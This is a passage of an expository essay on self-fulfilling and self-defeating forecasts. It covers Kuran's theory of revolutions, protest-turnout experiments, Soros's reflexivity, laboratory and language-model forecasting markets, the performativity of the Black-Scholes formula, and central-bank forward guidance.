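Iran is Kuran's main case. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position to be very secure, but 16 months later he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, kept announcing that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to put down the unrest. Kuran argues that Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations to convince the Shah's supporters that the regime was finished, which made it safer for them to desert.

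Kuran later explained the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe in the same way. By hiding their dislike of communist rule, people misled everyone, including one another, about whether an uprising could succeed. In East Germany, modest Monday demonstrations in Leipzig went on for weeks before the huge protests that led to the fall of the Berlin Wall. Kuran had presented his theory at a conference in March 1988, so he did not invent it to fit these events. But no one could have used it to predict when they would happen.

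His own argument weakens his evidence for hidden discontent. Much of what he reports about private resentment in Iran comes from accounts people gave after the revolution. He points out that once a revolution has succeeded, people find it prudent to exaggerate how early they turned against the old regime. Some of the apparently hidden discontent may therefore be invented. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* reports a computer simulation of the theory that produced rare but sweeping upheavals, like those in history. The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it brought down any particular government.

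Kuran returned to the subject in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), where he concluded that revolutions will inevitably continue to surprise people. His argument is strongest for their timing, since a trivial event can push expectations past the tipping point. Researchers can to some extent find out whether a country is vulnerable, because they can measure hidden opinions.

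In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested whether students in Hong Kong hid their political views. They asked one group directly whether they supported violence in pursuit of the city's political rights, and 22 per cent said yes. Another group saw the same statement in a list with others and reported only how many they agreed with. By comparing these totals with those for a list without the sensitive statement, the researchers estimated real support at about 39 per cent. They found no clear gap between direct and indirect answers on three other questions, including independence for Hong Kong.

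Publishing such a survey could set off the revolution it was meant to assess. Kuran notes that if people learned how many others were hiding their views, expectations might jump past the tipping point. If people believed the survey and reacted this way, a report that the country was close to revolution would be self-fulfilling.

### Does a larger expected crowd attract people?

An experiment in Saudi Arabia shows that learning other people's private views can change behaviour. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh. About 87 per cent privately agreed that women should be free to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session, then offered everyone a job-matching service for their wives.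 Of the men told the figure, 32 per cent signed up, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the wives in the first group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent in the second.

These men had learned what others thought but not how many wives were going to work. The experiment by Cantoni and colleagues was closer to a forecast of turnout. It concerned the march that Hong Kong's democrats held every 1 July, and 1,234 students completed the experiment.

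1. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked the students whether they planned to go. They also asked them to guess how many others planned to go and how many would actually turn up, and paid a bonus for accurate guesses.
2. The answers showed that 17 per cent planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told this to a random two-thirds of the students and asked everyone to guess the turnout again.
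3. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone.

The figure raised some students' expectations and lowered others', so the effects on marching could have cancelled out on average. The researchers therefore analysed the two groups separately. Students who had guessed less than 17 per cent came to expect a larger turnout and were less likely to march than similar students who had not heard the figure. Those who had guessed more came to expect a smaller turnout and were more likely to march.

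The students reported their own attendance, but the researchers had good reasons to trust the answers. The march had been peaceful, and the list method had shown that students were open about opinions more extreme than support for a march. If students had taken the message as a hint to go, those who heard a high figure would have been more likely to march, but the opposite happened. A bigger reason for caution is that only 3 per cent of the students went, fewer than 40 people, so the result depends on the choices of a few people.

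Cantoni and colleagues found some evidence for several reasons why a large expected crowd might keep people at home. Some students may have thought the march would succeed without them. The students also thought a violent crackdown was more likely if the crowd was large. And marching in a small crowd shows commitment more clearly, which matters to people who want their friends to notice it.

The authors think such motives are most likely to prevail in long-running movements and under governments that allow some protest. A Hong Kong student who stays at home can march next year. In a single uprising that will end with either the dictator or the movement crushed, they expect a large crowd to attract people, as in Kuran's model. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2020), Bursztyn, Cantoni and some of the same colleagues report that one year's turnout also affects the next year's. Students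 whom they had induced to attend one protest were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed.

An organiser who announces a huge crowd may therefore help or harm his march. If high expected turnout attracts people strongly enough, there can be a tipping point, and a high forecast can push turnout past it. If high expected turnout deters people, the curve of R slopes downwards, as it did for wheat, and meets the diagonal at most once. If the forecast is above that point, fewer people come than predicted. Organisers of the July marches consistently gave higher estimates of the crowd than independent counters did, and the police gave lower ones. If these students were typical, both sides may have been discouraging their own supporters and encouraging their opponents.

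The same person can also react both ways. Granovetter describes a cautious rioter who joins when half the crowd has joined but leaves when the share passes 90 per cent, because he expects a riot that large to bring reprisals. Suppose everyone in Granovetter's first crowd also stays away if the forecast is above 60. Every forecast up to 60 is then only one person too low, but any higher forecast brings nobody, so no forecast comes true.

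## Do beliefs and prices drive each other into booms and busts, as Soros claims?

Share traders guess every day what others will pay, and their guesses help set the price on which they base their next guess. The investor George Soros believes that this loop explains financial booms and crashes. He called it *reflexivity* and built a theory on it in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). Reflexivity in Soros's sense requires only that people act on their own beliefs, whereas a reflexive prediction requires a published forecast.

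### Fallibility and reflexivity

Soros studied at the London School of Economics in the early 1950s, with Popper as his tutor. Popper taught that nobody can be certain of a theory, while the economics textbooks assumed that buyers and sellers had perfect knowledge. In *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, Soros (2014) replaces that assumption with two of his own. *Fallibility* means people who take part in a situation never understand it perfectly. *Reflexivity* means they act on their imperfect views and so change the situation.

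Soros says that thinking has a *cognitive function*, in which the world shapes people's beliefs as they try to understand it, and a *manipulative function*, in which their beliefs shape the world as they try to change it to their advantage. When both operate at once, the facts no longer provide an independent check on what people believe. For example, if someone says "I love you", the other person's response may change the speaker's feelings, and with them the truth of the statement, whereas whether it is raining does not depend on what anyone thinks.

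Soros calls the combination of fallibility and reflexivity the "human uncertainty principle". The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. The uncertainty in Heisenberg's principle in physics follows the laws of probability, but Soros thinks human affairs often involve uncertainty in Knight's sense, which statistics cannot quantify.

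Negative feedback brings people's views and the actual situation closer together, and may end in an equilibrium. Positive feedback drives them further apart, until the views become so unrealistic that people have to abandon them. Economists usually treat equilibrium as the normal state of a market, whereas Soros treats it as a rare extreme.

### How a high share price improves the company

Soros's most distinctive claim is that a wrong share price can change the company itself, for example through the issue of new shares. He complains that behavioural economists study how people misprice assets but ignore how the mispricing then affects the assets.

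Suppose a company has 1 million shares and earns $1 million a year, and enthusiastic investors pay 30 times earnings, or $30 a share. It issues 500,000 new shares and spends the $15 million on a dull company that costs only ten times its earnings. After the share price rises, it issues another 500,000 shares and buys another such company.

| | Shares | Yearly earnings | Earnings per share | Price at 30 times earnings |
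|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.00 | $30 |
| After one purchase | 1.5 million | $2.5 million | $1.67 | $50 |
| After two purchases | 2.0 million | $5.0 million | $2.50 | $75 |

Earnings per share have risen by 150 per cent although none of the businesses has improved. Investors paid a high price because they expected fast growth, and the high price produced that growth. If they lose faith and pay only ten times earnings, the shares drop to $25. Each new share then raises only enough to buy as much in earnings as an existing share already has, so further purchases no longer increase earnings per share.

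American conglomerates, companies that own businesses in unrelated industries, grew by such purchases in the 1960s. According to Skidelsky (2001), in *The World on a String*, Soros used their boom as the model for an eight-stage sequence. For the invented company it would run like this:

1. Earnings per share begin to rise, but few investors notice.
2. Investors notice and bid up the price, which makes the next purchase more profitable.
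3. A setback in earnings or confidence tests the trend.
4. The trend survives, and investors become so sure of it that further setbacks don't shake them.
5. The price runs further and further ahead of what the purchases can justify, until investors see that it has.
6. In a "twilight period", people go on buying although they no longer believe in the company.
7. The trend turns down, the price loses its last support, and the shares crash.
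8. Pessimism goes too far, earnings steady, and the price partly recovers.

In a lecture transcribed by Hedge Fund Alpha, Soros placed the turning point of the conglomerate boom at Leasco's failure to take over a large New York bank. He also said busts are shorter and steeper than booms because falling prices force people to sell positions they can no longer support. He applied the same reasoning to American property trusts in the early 1970s, whose overpriced shares gave them cheap capital, and his fund made money on both the rise and the collapse.

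Lending can work the same way. Easier credit raises property prices, so fewer borrowers default and banks relax their standards further. Yet banks lend against the value of property and assume that this value doesn't depend on how much they lend. Soros thinks lenders to countries such as Brazil made a similar mistake in the 1970s. They judged a country by ratios such as its debt to its national income, and their own loans improved the ratios.

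### Objections, and Soros's answers

Economists largely ignored the theory. Robert Solow was an exception, and he criticized how Soros handled variables. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books compared this complaint to accusing a carpenter of not knowing how to use a chisel. The reviewer thought Solow had a point, but suspected that Soros's main offence was challenging economists in their own field.

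Soros argues that the outcome is uncertain because each of his two functions depends on the other, so neither has an independent variable. But economists routinely solve circular problems, including the one that produces the $6 wheat forecast, so circularity alone doesn't show that the outcome is uncertain. Soros needs his further claim that people's views and events influence each other without determining each other, so that nobody can write down the two equations.

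Soros replied to critics who said he was stating the obvious that they were right up to a point, but that the idea deserved attention because economists had gone to such lengths to ignore it. His article appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Economic Methodology* that also carried responses from 18 scholars, according to INET Oxford, a research institute. Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, credited him with explaining how two feedback loops connect the two functions. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, agreed with him that existing economic models assume away fallibility in Knight's sense. Some contributors described research funded by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which Soros had helped to found.

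Beinhocker (2013) tried to make the idea precise in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*. His reflexive system needs an environment and at least one agent with a goal, a way of perceiving the environment, a way of acting on it, and an internal model that links the two. A thermostat has all of these, so Beinhocker excludes it by also requiring that agents can revise their models, including the rules themselves, and that the system is complex, with many different agents or with effects out of proportion to their causes. Agents can learn by revising their models, but complexity makes it hard for them to learn correctly, so they remain fallible.

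Economists could answer that they already had a theory of two-way feedback. Under the assumption of *rational expectations*, which John Muth introduced in 1961, people's forecasts match what the economist's own model predicts, so the outcome is a fixed point. Beinhocker replies that this assumption ignores the limits to knowledge that make a reflexive system hard to predict.

His definition also covers animals and machines that meet its conditions, which contradicts Soros's claim that reflexivity separates the social sciences from the natural ones. In a postscript, Soros conceded that there is a spectrum between the two, and that a rigid separation could do more harm than good in the long run.

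A more damaging objection is that the theory predicts too little for anyone to refute it. In the lecture, Soros said that the order of the stages is predictable but their length and strength are not, and that government intervention or other negative feedback can end the sequence at any point. A boom that fades quietly therefore doesn't count against the theory. He admits that his theory is pseudo-scientific by Popper's standards, but says that the rival theory of efficient markets is too, and that his explains crashes better.

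Soros offers his own trading as a test of the theory. He treats each investment as a conjecture, compares his expectations with the market price, and reconsiders when the price moves against him. He reports that this worked in public markets but not in private companies, which have no continuous market price to check his expectations against. His long record of profits is some evidence that he could read markets, but it is weak evidence for the theory, because other investors have grown rich with different theories or none, and he may have relied on unwritten judgement.

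### Markets made of forecasts

The part of the theory about positive and negative feedback is easier to test. In *learning-to-forecast experiments*, participants only predict a price, and the price depends on their predictions. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) compared two versions. The experiment put 78 people into thirteen markets of six, as described earlier in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004). In one version, a high average forecast lowered the price, as in the wheat market. In the other, it raised the price, as in a market for shares.

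The rules were as follows, where A is the average forecast:

- high forecasts lower the price: price = 20/21 × (123 − A)
- high forecasts raise the price: price = 20/21 × (A + 3)

The computer also added a small random amount each time. The participants did not know the rules or see one another's forecasts. In each of 50 rounds, they earned up to 1,300 points for accuracy, and nothing if they were off by seven or more.

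| Average forecast | Price if high forecasts lower it | Price if high forecasts raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79 | 41 |
| 60 | **60** | **60** |
| 80 | 41 | 79 |

In both markets, 60 is the only forecast that comes true if everyone makes it. In the market where high forecasts lowered the price, people typically found this forecast within about ten rounds. In the market where high forecasts raised the price, the price tended to swing widely or stay away from 60 for long periods.

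The payments help to explain the difference. If everyone forecasts 80 in the first kind of market, they miss by 39 and earn nothing, so they soon change their minds. In the second kind, they miss by one and earn about 1,276 points out of 1,300. Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and Almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria*, calls such outcomes "almost self-fulfilling". People in the second kind of market had little reason to abandon a wrong forecast they shared. They also extrapolated, on average adding about two-thirds of the latest price change to their forecasts, while people in the first kind ignored the trend.

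Hommes sets Soros's view against that of Muth, who argued that individual mistakes hardly matter unless they are strongly correlated, because otherwise they cancel out. Where high forecasts raised the price, people coordinated on the same mistake, although they could communicate only through the price. Muth's assumption that mistakes cancel out therefore works well for goods like wheat and badly for assets like shares.

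A 2008 experiment by Hommes and other colleagues came closer to a stock market. Groups of six people forecast the price of a share that paid an average dividend of 3 a round while cash earned 5 per cent, which made the share worth 3/0.05 = 60. Each round's price was the average forecast for the next round plus 3, all divided by 1.05. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) later counted a bubble when the price was above 300 for at least three rounds, and found one in five of the six groups. The bubbles took about 16 rounds to build and peaked at about 790 on average, and prices then lost half their peak value in about three rounds.

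Soros describes slow booms and steep busts, but the experimenters had set a hidden limit of 1,000 on forecasts, and prices crashed after people ran into it. These crashes therefore don't show that a bubble bursts because people stop believing in it. Prices in the markets of Heemeijer and colleagues turned round without such a limit. In another experiment, computer traders that always expected a price of 60 gained influence as the price moved away from 60. Prices still oscillated in some groups but did not take off.

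Hommes also fitted a similar model to American share prices from 1950 to 2012. Some investors in the model expect the gap between a share's price and its underlying value to shrink by about 5 per cent a quarter, and others expect it to grow by 3.5 per cent. Investors gradually switch to whichever forecasting rule has recently earned more. In the model, good news about the internet started the boom of the late 1990s, and investors who expected the gap to grow enlarged it. The model can therefore reproduce a known boom, which is easier than predicting a new one.

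### Language models as forecasters

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) reran the market experiments of Heemeijer and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, large language models of the kind behind chatbots. Like people, the models followed trends only in the market where high forecasts raised the price, though their strategies varied less. In that market, the price settled slightly above 60 with GPT-4, while GPT-3.5 produced a slow boom and bust. The boom ended when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it wrote that it expected the price to keep rising. Random noise was enough to cause the turn, without the loss of faith that Soros uses to explain turning points.

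*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models that traded instead of only forecasting, and found that prices stayed close to the asset's underlying value and rarely showed the human pattern of boom and bust. Saxena and colleagues found much more variety when they tested 15 models in the 2008 market. With six copies of the same model, five models produced bubbles, three kept prices at or very near 60, and the other seven did neither. The researchers then combined six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after 25 calm rounds.

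Models that forecast the share's true value of 60 when grouped with copies of themselves stopped doing so when grouped with other models. When Gemini-3-Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that produces bubbles, it began at 60 but soon started to predict what the others would predict. It earned an average of 536 points a round, against 388 for the others, and the bubbles rose and fell faster than they did without it. Abandoning 60 was sensible, because if five forecasters keep predicting 200 while the sixth predicts 60, the price is 171 and the sixth earns nothing.

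Gemini-3-Flash had an unfair advantage. It sometimes mentioned the price equation, which it had not been given, so its training data probably included descriptions of the original experiment. Saxena and colleagues argue that this did not drive their main results, because no model reproduced the human results exactly, and Qwen3-14B, which came closest, showed no sign of having been trained on such descriptions.

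### Reaching the self-consistent forecast

Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a self-consistent forecast exists and left a well-informed forecaster to find it. Traders in Soros's markets have no such forecaster, and the experiments suggest that whether they find the forecast themselves depends largely on whether higher forecasts push prices up or down.

Positive feedback can also mislead a forecaster whom everyone believes. Suppose he enters the market where high forecasts raise the price, forecasts 80 in the first round, and then always forecasts the previous round's price. Without the random amounts, the price goes to 79, then 78.1, then 77.3, and is still about 70 after 14 rounds. He never misses by more than one point, so his record looks excellent even though his forecasts are far from 60. In the market where high forecasts lower the price, his first forecast of 80 would miss by 39.

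Soros goes further, because in his theory high share prices can change what a company is worth. At ten times earnings, the invented conglomerate was worth $10 a share before the boom and $25 after it made two purchases with overpriced shares. When the price crashes to $25, the original shareholders still have more than they started with, at the expense of those who bought at $30 and $50. The laboratory markets and Hommes's model of American shares test how beliefs and prices drive each other, but not Soros's claim that prices change the companies. The laboratory shares are worth 60 however high their price goes, and Hommes's model takes dividends as given.

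## Can an economic model make itself true, or false?

Soros thought that investors' mistaken beliefs could change the companies they invest in. Economists' theories can also change a market if traders, banks and regulators use them. The French sociologist Michel Callon argued in 1998 that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". By economics he meant everything people do to understand or equip markets, inside or outside universities. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied the claim to academic finance by studying a formula for pricing options.

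### Grades of performativity

*Performativity* is the power of a model, theory or forecast to change the thing it describes. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, distinguished three grades, each a special case of the one before it:

- *generic*: people outside universities use the model
- *effective*: their use of it makes a difference to what happens
- *Barnesian*, after the sociologist Barry Barnes: their use of it makes the economy more like the model

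When people's use of a model makes the economy less like it, MacKenzie calls this *counterperformativity*.

American officials used game theory to design auctions of radio frequencies. Some critics suggest that the auctions would have turned out much the same anyway, in which case the theory was performative only in the generic sense. Index funds are a better candidate for performativity in the Barnesian sense. The Capital Asset Pricing Model, a theory from the 1960s, implied that all investors hold risky assets in the same proportions, which was plainly false. Economists also doubted that fund managers could beat the market, and their doubts led to funds that hold the shares in a market index. As these funds became popular, the model's prediction became more accurate.

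The same trades can make one economic claim more accurate and another less accurate. When researchers published patterns in share prices that contradicted the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all available information, investors traded on the patterns and often removed them, which brought prices closer to what the hypothesis predicts.

Healy (2006), in *mackenzies engine*, warns that it may be too easy to call a theory performative. Unlike Halley's comet, a market exists only because people keep it going, so in a weak sense people "perform" every market. Barnesian performativity is harder to establish, because it requires evidence that the market moved towards the model and that the model's users caused the move.

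### The option formula

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the *strike price*, and a put option is the right to sell a share at the strike price. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what options should cost. Robert C. Merton, whose father had coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", derived the formula in a different way.

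The main idea is that a trader can copy an option with shares and borrowed money. Suppose a share costs $100 and will cost either $110 or $90 in a month, and loans are interest-free. An option to buy the share for $100 will then be worth either $10 or nothing. A trader gets the same result if he buys half a share for $50, using $45 of borrowed money. In a month his half share is worth $55 or $45, so after he repays the loan he has $10 or nothing. The copy costs $5, so the option must cost $5 too. If it cost $6, anyone could sell the option, buy the copy and keep a dollar without risk.

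The price is $5 however likely the share is to rise. Scholes was amazed when the share's expected return dropped out of the equation. The size of the swings matters, though. If the share could go to $120 or $80, the same reasoning gives $10. The real formula lets the share price move at every instant while the trader keeps adjusting his copy of the option. Its inputs are the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the *volatility*, a measure of how much the share price swings. Traders can look up all except the volatility.

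But they can run the formula backwards. If the option in the example sells for $8, people are pricing it as if the share would move by $16. An option's *implied volatility* is the volatility at which the formula gives its market price. Options on the same share that expire on the same day depend on the same swings in its price, so if the formula is right, they all have the same implied volatility, and a graph of implied volatility against strike price is a flat line.

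### How prices in Chicago came to fit

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options exchange, opened in the year the formula appeared. Black and Scholes had already tested the formula on a broker's records from New York's older, informal options market. The fit was approximate, and sellers generally got better prices than the formula gave. Dan Galai, a doctoral student, was the first academic to test the formula in Chicago, according to *Cboe Global Markets*, an article on the exchange's history. He used the first six months of trading, and *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) reports that he found a larger gap between the formula and market prices than there had been in New York. By the second half of the 1970s, the gap was too small to matter economically. The economist Mark Rubinstein tested trades from 1976 to 1978 and found a good fit by the standards of social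 science.

Researchers could not measure the gap very precisely, because an option often has no single market price. Rubinstein found options on the camera company Polaroid selling for $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share stayed at $37.50. He used averages and discarded trades from the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day. Black (1976) wrote in *All That's Wrong with the Black-Scholes Model*, published in his newsletter for options traders, that an option's calculated value rarely equalled its price exactly.

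In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) give two reasons for the improvement. Traders used the theory for *arbitrage* (profiting from price differences at little or no risk), and markets changed in ways that made the theory's assumptions more accurate.

Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders used to find options that were expensive or cheap compared with others on the same share. If one option had an implied volatility of 30 per cent and another 20 per cent, a trader could sell the first and buy the second, so that gains and losses from the share's movements largely cancelled out. If enough traders did this, the first price would fall and the second rise until the two implied volatilities agreed. These trades, known as spreading, flatten the line that researchers used to test the formula.

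But spreading cannot put the line at the right height. If both options have an implied volatility of 25 per cent and the share's real volatility is 15 per cent, both are too expensive, but a trader who only compares them with each other has no reason to trade. Prices could therefore pass the main test even if every option on the share were overpriced.

MacKenzie has several reasons for not simply calling this a self-fulfilling prophecy. One is that a model can take effect through price sheets or software even if the people using them doubt the model or have never heard of it. The credibility condition is therefore weaker, since a trader only needs to expect that following the sheet will be profitable.

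The formula also assumed that trading cost nothing and that people could buy shares entirely with borrowed money. In 1973 commissions were high, and a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation T banned buying shares entirely on credit. Regulators later let *market makers*, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell options, borrow the full cost of shares they held to offset their risk, provided they held close to the amount the formula prescribed. The formula thus helped make one of its own assumptions true. Trading costs also fell, partly because of new technology.

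Respectability helped the exchange grow. The exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that he never again heard the word "gambling" applied to options, and he credited the formula. But he was speaking in 1999, about a quarter of a century later, and *An Economic Evaluation of Organized Options Markets* (Rubinstein, 1979) attributed the "new respectability" of options to the exchanges. By the end of 1977, investors could buy listed options on 217 companies' shares.

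### Was the formula simply right?

MacKenzie does not claim that traders could have made any formula true. Suppose Black and Scholes had made a mistake that doubled the formula's prices. In the example above, the option would sell for $10, and anyone could sell it, buy the copy for $5 and keep the other $5. Traders who followed the formula would soon lose money and drop it.

This concession leads to a rival explanation. If only a sound formula can survive, perhaps Chicago's prices would have reached the right level anyway, as trading became cheaper and traders gained experience. Mixon (2009) supports part of this view. He found that not all aspects of option pricing changed with the boom in option trading, and concluded that the formula refined what traders were already doing. He sees the opening of the exchanges as a direct cause of the boom and the formula as a secondary factor.

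The mathematician Edward Thorp had been using nearly the same formula in private since 1967, lacking only the adjustment that discounts the option's future value to the present. He and his collaborator Sheen Kassouf regularly earned far more than the safe interest rate on options and shares that offset each other's risk, which the published theory implies nobody can do. Evidently, a few private users were not enough to correct market prices. Prices came into line with the formula after Black and Scholes published it, but the exchange opened in the same year, so the timing cannot separate the formula's effect from that of organised trading.

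If organised trading had been enough on its own, prices in Chicago should have fitted the formula better than prices in New York from the beginning, but they fitted worse. That could reflect a new exchange's early difficulties. The exemption from Regulation T is harder to reconcile with the rival explanation, because it shows that people's use of the formula removed one of the obstacles to arbitrage. The strongest evidence that the formula was not simply right comes from 1987, when the fit broke down even though traders knew the formula well and trading was cheaper than in 1973.

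### The crash of October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 per cent. Futures on the broader S&P 500 index, contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, fell by 29 per cent. The formula assumes that share prices follow a random process in which extreme changes are very rare. On that assumption, the futures had about a 1 in 10¹⁶⁰ chance of falling that far.

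The crash nearly closed the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded. Every evening, people who had lost money had to pay those who had gained, usually about $120 million in total. That night they owed 20 times as much, and by morning $400 million was still missing. The exchange's leader, Leo Melamed, persuaded a bank to guarantee the missing money three minutes before trading began. Meanwhile, banks that feared securities firms would fail were refusing them the credit they needed to survive. MacKenzie compares this to the run on Merton's bank.

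Some investors had been using option theory in a technique called *portfolio insurance*, which copies a put option by selling shares or futures as prices fall. Suppose a fund wants three months' protection against a share price below $90. With a volatility of 20 per cent and no interest, the formula implies that it should hold about 87 of every 100 shares when the price is $100, 52 if the price soon drops to $90, and 13 if it drops to $80. One small fund can do this without affecting anyone else, and the theory assumes that all trading is like this. If many large funds do it together, their sales push the price down further, so they have to sell again.

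In that case, people's use of option theory helped cause the sort of fall that the theory treats as practically impossible. This would be counterperformativity, but MacKenzie concludes that nobody can determine how much portfolio insurance added to the crash.

After the crash, the flat line of implied volatilities became a lasting slope, the *volatility skew*, with the highest implied volatilities at low strike prices. For example, with a volatility of 20 per cent and no interest, the formula gives a value of 71 cents for the right to sell a $100 share for $90 in three months. If the implied volatility for that strike price is 30 per cent, the option costs $2.02. Protection against a large fall has become much more expensive than the original formula predicts.

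The skew seems too large to be explained only by traders having learned that prices can jump and charging accordingly. That explanation would also give up the claim that the formula was right, and keep only the claim that prices follow what traders reasonably expect. The economist Jens Jackwerth found in 2000 that the ways real price movements depart from the formula's assumption do not fully explain the skew. MacKenzie suggests, tentatively, that the skew also serves to protect the market against another crash that could bankrupt its market makers.

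Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, argues that the model never became self-fulfilling, and that the crash proves the financial world never fitted the theory beneath it. He is right about share prices, because using the formula did not make them move as it assumes. But option prices did fit the model for about a decade, partly because of traders. In MacKenzie's terms, the formula was Barnesian for option prices during that period. Fortune (1996), in *Anomalies in Option Pricing*, used almost half a million later trades to examine where the model falls short. Traders now use many modified versions of the formula, but most still rely on the idea of copying an option with simpler assets.

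### Is "performative" the right word?

The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for statements that do something instead of describing something. Someone who says "I promise" in the right circumstances has made a promise by saying so. The philosopher Uskali Mäki objects that economic models don't work like this. In Lowe's account of Mäki's argument, announcing a model does not create the market it describes. People have to use the model, and their actions then change the market.

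The option case supports Mäki. Publishing the formula did not by itself make prices conform to it; traders had to buy and sell until prices moved. Whether we call this effect "performative" matters because it affects what counts as evidence. We don't need a statistical study to show that saying "I promise" makes a promise, but a claim that a formula changed prices needs evidence of what prices would have been without it. Barnes's own examples are closer to Austin's. A piece of paper is money because people collectively treat it as money, and no chain of trades is needed to make it so.

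The word has also led people to make stronger claims than the evidence allows. Two management scholars, Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss, worried that if theories create what they describe, science can no longer aim to understand an objective reality. Mäki sees no such threat, because economics is a social activity whose effects social scientists can study like any others. Computer scientists now use "performative" for predictions that change the data they predict. In that field, *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) calls the option case "the canonical demonstration" of a model that made itself true, although MacKenzie calls his own account a conjecture.

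### Does studying economics make people selfish?

According to MacKenzie, the Chicago options exchange existed only because people worked on it without pay, although each could have left the work to others. Economics students might have been less willing to volunteer. They contributed less than anyone else in Marwell and Ames's experiments, but those experiments did not show whether their training was the reason.

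Later researchers found similar differences but disagreed about the cause. John Carter and Michael Irons (1991) had students bargain over money. First-year economics students already differed from other students about as much as final-year ones did, which suggests that selfish people choose economics. Björn Frank and Günther Schulze (2000) also found evidence for this explanation. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would, for example, return lost money. Compared with answers in an astronomy class, those in one economics class became less honest, although the study measured only what students said they would do.

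Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) had better evidence, because they tracked students' actual donations to two causes over time. Students who specialised in economics gave less than others, but their courses did not seem to be the reason. Students of other subjects gave less after taking an economics course. So economics may attract students who already give less, and its courses may lead other students to give less.

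In 2005 Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued that economics makes people more selfish by teaching them that selfishness is common and acceptable. They acknowledged that none of the studies had tested whether changes in belief caused the changes in behaviour. Lowe found that more than 1,000 publications had cited their article by 2017, and that most of the 50 or so he sampled repeated its conclusions without criticism.

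Lowe's test is whether people's use of a theory has brought the world closer to it. Selection doesn't meet this test, because selfish students who choose economics would have been just as selfish without the lectures. Applying the test also requires specifying what the world has come closer to. This is easy for options, since researchers can measure how flat the line of implied volatilities is. It is less clear for economics students, because a course contains many models and economists often intend the assumption of self-interest as a simplification or as advice.

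Ferraro and his colleagues think that theories also spread through the design of organisations, and so could affect people who have never studied economics. Suppose a manager assumes that employees care only about money and pays them solely for their own sales. Employees now lose income when they help colleagues, so some stop helping, which seems to confirm the manager's assumption. Comparing economics students with others would not reveal this effect, because both groups may go on to work under the same pay scheme. A researcher would have to compare similar workers under different schemes.

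## Can a central bank steer an economy by publishing forecasts?

A central bank that forecasts its own interest rate has more control over the outcome than Black and Scholes had over option prices, because it also sets that rate. It directly controls only the rate on very short loans, mostly overnight ones between banks. But families and firms care about what a loan costs over several years, and that depends on where lenders expect the short rate to go.

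Suppose the short rate is 4 per cent and everybody expects it to fall to 2 per cent next year. A lender can make one two-year loan or two one-year loans in succession, so a two-year loan will cost about 3 per cent a year, though in practice lenders usually want a little extra for tying up their money. If the central bank now forecasts that the short rate will stay at 4 per cent, and people believe it, the cost of a two-year loan rises to 4 per cent a year immediately. A baker who wanted to borrow for an oven that would earn 3.5 per cent a year drops the plan, although the central bank has only published a forecast.

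Economists call such statements about future rates *forward guidance*. They matter most when the short-term rate is already near zero, as it was in the United States from December 2008, because the bank then has little room to cut it.

### A forecaster who sets the outcome

In a hypothetical economy, next year's inflation is 5 per cent minus half the interest rate people expect, and the central bank prefers to set its rate one point above inflation.

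| Published forecast of the rate | Inflation that follows | Rate the bank then wants to set |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 5% |
| 4% | 3% | **4%** |
| 5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

Only a forecast of 4 per cent is self-consistent, for the same reason that only $6 was in the wheat market. But the bank, unlike the wheat economist, can publish 5 per cent and then set the rate at 5 per cent, even though inflation no longer requires a rate that high. Readers therefore have to decide whether the bank is predicting the rate it will want to set or promising to set that rate regardless.

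To fill in such a table, the bank must know how people respond to its own announcements, and past data can mislead it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the *Lucas critique*, in 1976 against the statistical models that governments then used to compare policies. The patterns in the data came from decisions that people had based on the policy of the time. If the policy changes, those decisions change too, and the old patterns no longer hold.

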